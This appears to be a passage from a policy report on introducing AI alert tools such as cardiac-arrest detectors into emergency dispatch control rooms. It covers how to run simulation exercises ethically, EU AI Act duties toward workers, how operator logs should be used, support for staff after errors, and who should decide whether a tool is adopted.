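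A volunteer playing a trapped victim is supposed to cry for help, so rescuers may not realise when she means it. The organisers therefore planned a briefing on "SanReal", their term for real injuries, and on "no play" procedures. A volunteer who calls a control room pretending that her child has stopped breathing needs a similar code word, and so does the operator who answers. The volunteer should also be able to choose another scenario without explaining why, in case the first is too close to her own experience.

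Compensation should be small enough that nobody takes part against their better judgment. *The Integration of Live Video Tools to Help Bystanders* describes emergency-call simulations in Geneva in which participants signed a consent form or stated their opposition before the session. They received an hour of free first-aid training, which seems about right as compensation.

The researchers also had to state on the Austrian ethics form whether they would deliberately mislead participants. A control room that tests its operators with planted wrong outputs would have to answer yes. It could reduce the deception by telling them beforehand that some outputs will be wrong, without saying which, and by going through the results with them afterwards.

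Above all, an exercise must not impede a real response. It is safest to bring in extra operators rather than use those on shift, and to run the simulated calls on separate lines and a separate copy of the dispatch software, so that nobody can send a real ambulance to an actor. One person should have authority to stop the exercise as soon as the control room gets busy. Everyone on duty must also know about the exercise, since Hawaii's false missile alert began with an unannounced drill.

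### From a trial to everyday use

Once a control room adopts a tool for ordinary work, an operator can't normally refuse it, just as she can't refuse the telephone system. Her protection then comes from employment law and her employer's policies.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to tell the affected workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at work. Employers must say that workers "will be subject to the use" of the system. A supplier could argue that this duty doesn't apply to a cardiac-arrest detector because it assesses callers, not operators, but the argument would be weak if the software also logs how each operator responds. The article does not require workers' agreement, and it leaves consultation to other EU and national laws. A 2002 EU directive gives employees at larger organisations a right to consultation on major changes to their work,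 but it covers only bodies that carry out an economic activity, so some public control rooms may fall outside it.

The Act is stricter about software that evaluates staff. It treats AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as a separate high-risk category, which would cover a product that automatically scores operators' calls. Since February 2025, it has also banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that detects panic in callers' voices must therefore not also infer the operator's emotions from their tone.

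Ordinary logs are harder to regulate, because a control room needs them to find out whether oversight works. If managers also use them to discipline operators, the logs become less reliable. Suppose an operator knows that she can be disciplined for overriding a correct alert but never for accepting a false one. Her safest course is to accept every alert, and her record will look excellent even though ambulances go to people who don't need them.

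The figures for individual dispatchers are also misleading, because each one handles so few flagged cardiac arrests. Even if all 65 dispatchers in Copenhagen were equally good, two or three would miss at least three arrests in a year by chance, so a manager who disciplined the worst performers would mostly be punishing people for bad luck.

A reasonable policy would show managers results for the whole room or for groups of shifts, and send individual results only to the operator and a trainer. Disciplinary cases would have to start from something other than these results, such as a complaint about a call, and rely on the recording of that call. Because an employer who holds evidence of a dangerous operator must protect patients, the policy needs exceptions for recklessness and for a pattern of errors too large to be luck. Such a pattern should lead first to retraining. Operators and their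 representatives should see these exceptions in writing before the tool goes live. Data from a trial needs stricter protection, because operators gave it for research.

Support after an error also matters. Jamtli and colleagues found that dispatchers in Oslo lacked routine feedback on their calls. An operator in such a room might not learn that a patient died until she is under investigation herself. A trial can add to the distress, because an operator who missed a cardiac arrest while the software hid its alert might later wonder whether seeing the alert would have helped. The consent form should mention this possibility.

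Operators in that position need time away from the desk and a chance to talk to a trained colleague who has no part in the investigation. They should also hear how often others make the same decision in similar cases. Offering this automatically would be better than waiting for requests, since the people who feel worst may not ask. *The SEE-IT Trial* contacted callers within eight hours to ask for permission to survey their wellbeing six to eight weeks later, and a control room could follow up its own staff on a similar timetable.

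### Who decides whether to adopt a tool

Some people think that operators should help decide whether a control room adopts a tool. Operators know the work, they will carry much of the blame if the tool goes wrong, and they may notice harms that a buyer would miss. Mioch reports that in focus groups on AI in general, Dutch fire-service staff expected it to have only negative effects on privacy, trust, autonomy, identity and informed consent. When staff discussed the decision aid AIDA, one concern was that easier access to video of incidents would cause more post-traumatic stress, which a manager comparing products on accuracy might never have considered.

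Operators may also be more willing to use a tool they helped to choose. This is plausible, given how little effect the alerts had in Copenhagen, but neither trial tested it.

On the other view, management should decide whether to adopt a tool. The organisation is accountable to the public for its budget and results, while operators have their own interests, including keeping their authority. Operators can also misjudge how well they do without help. In Sweden, dispatchers' overrides appear to have made decisions worse, and a staff vote based on confidence in their own judgment could have kept out a tool that helped patients. A staff vote would also exclude patients, although a management board does too.

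This second view is more convincing on whether to buy a tool than on how to use it. Management should probably make the final decision on adoption, after publishing its reasons and answering the staff's objections. But operators have a much stronger claim to a binding say on matters that mainly affect them, such as who can see the logs, how much training they get and when the software may interrupt a call. German law already gives employees at private firms a similar say. Their elected works councils must agree before employers introduce equipment that can monitor staff, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree.

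Giving operators a say would not always slow adoption, since some of the Swedish dispatchers apparently wanted the ranking. Operators could also be the first to ask for a tool to be removed if it stops being useful. A control room should let them request a formal review without waiting for the next contract renewal.
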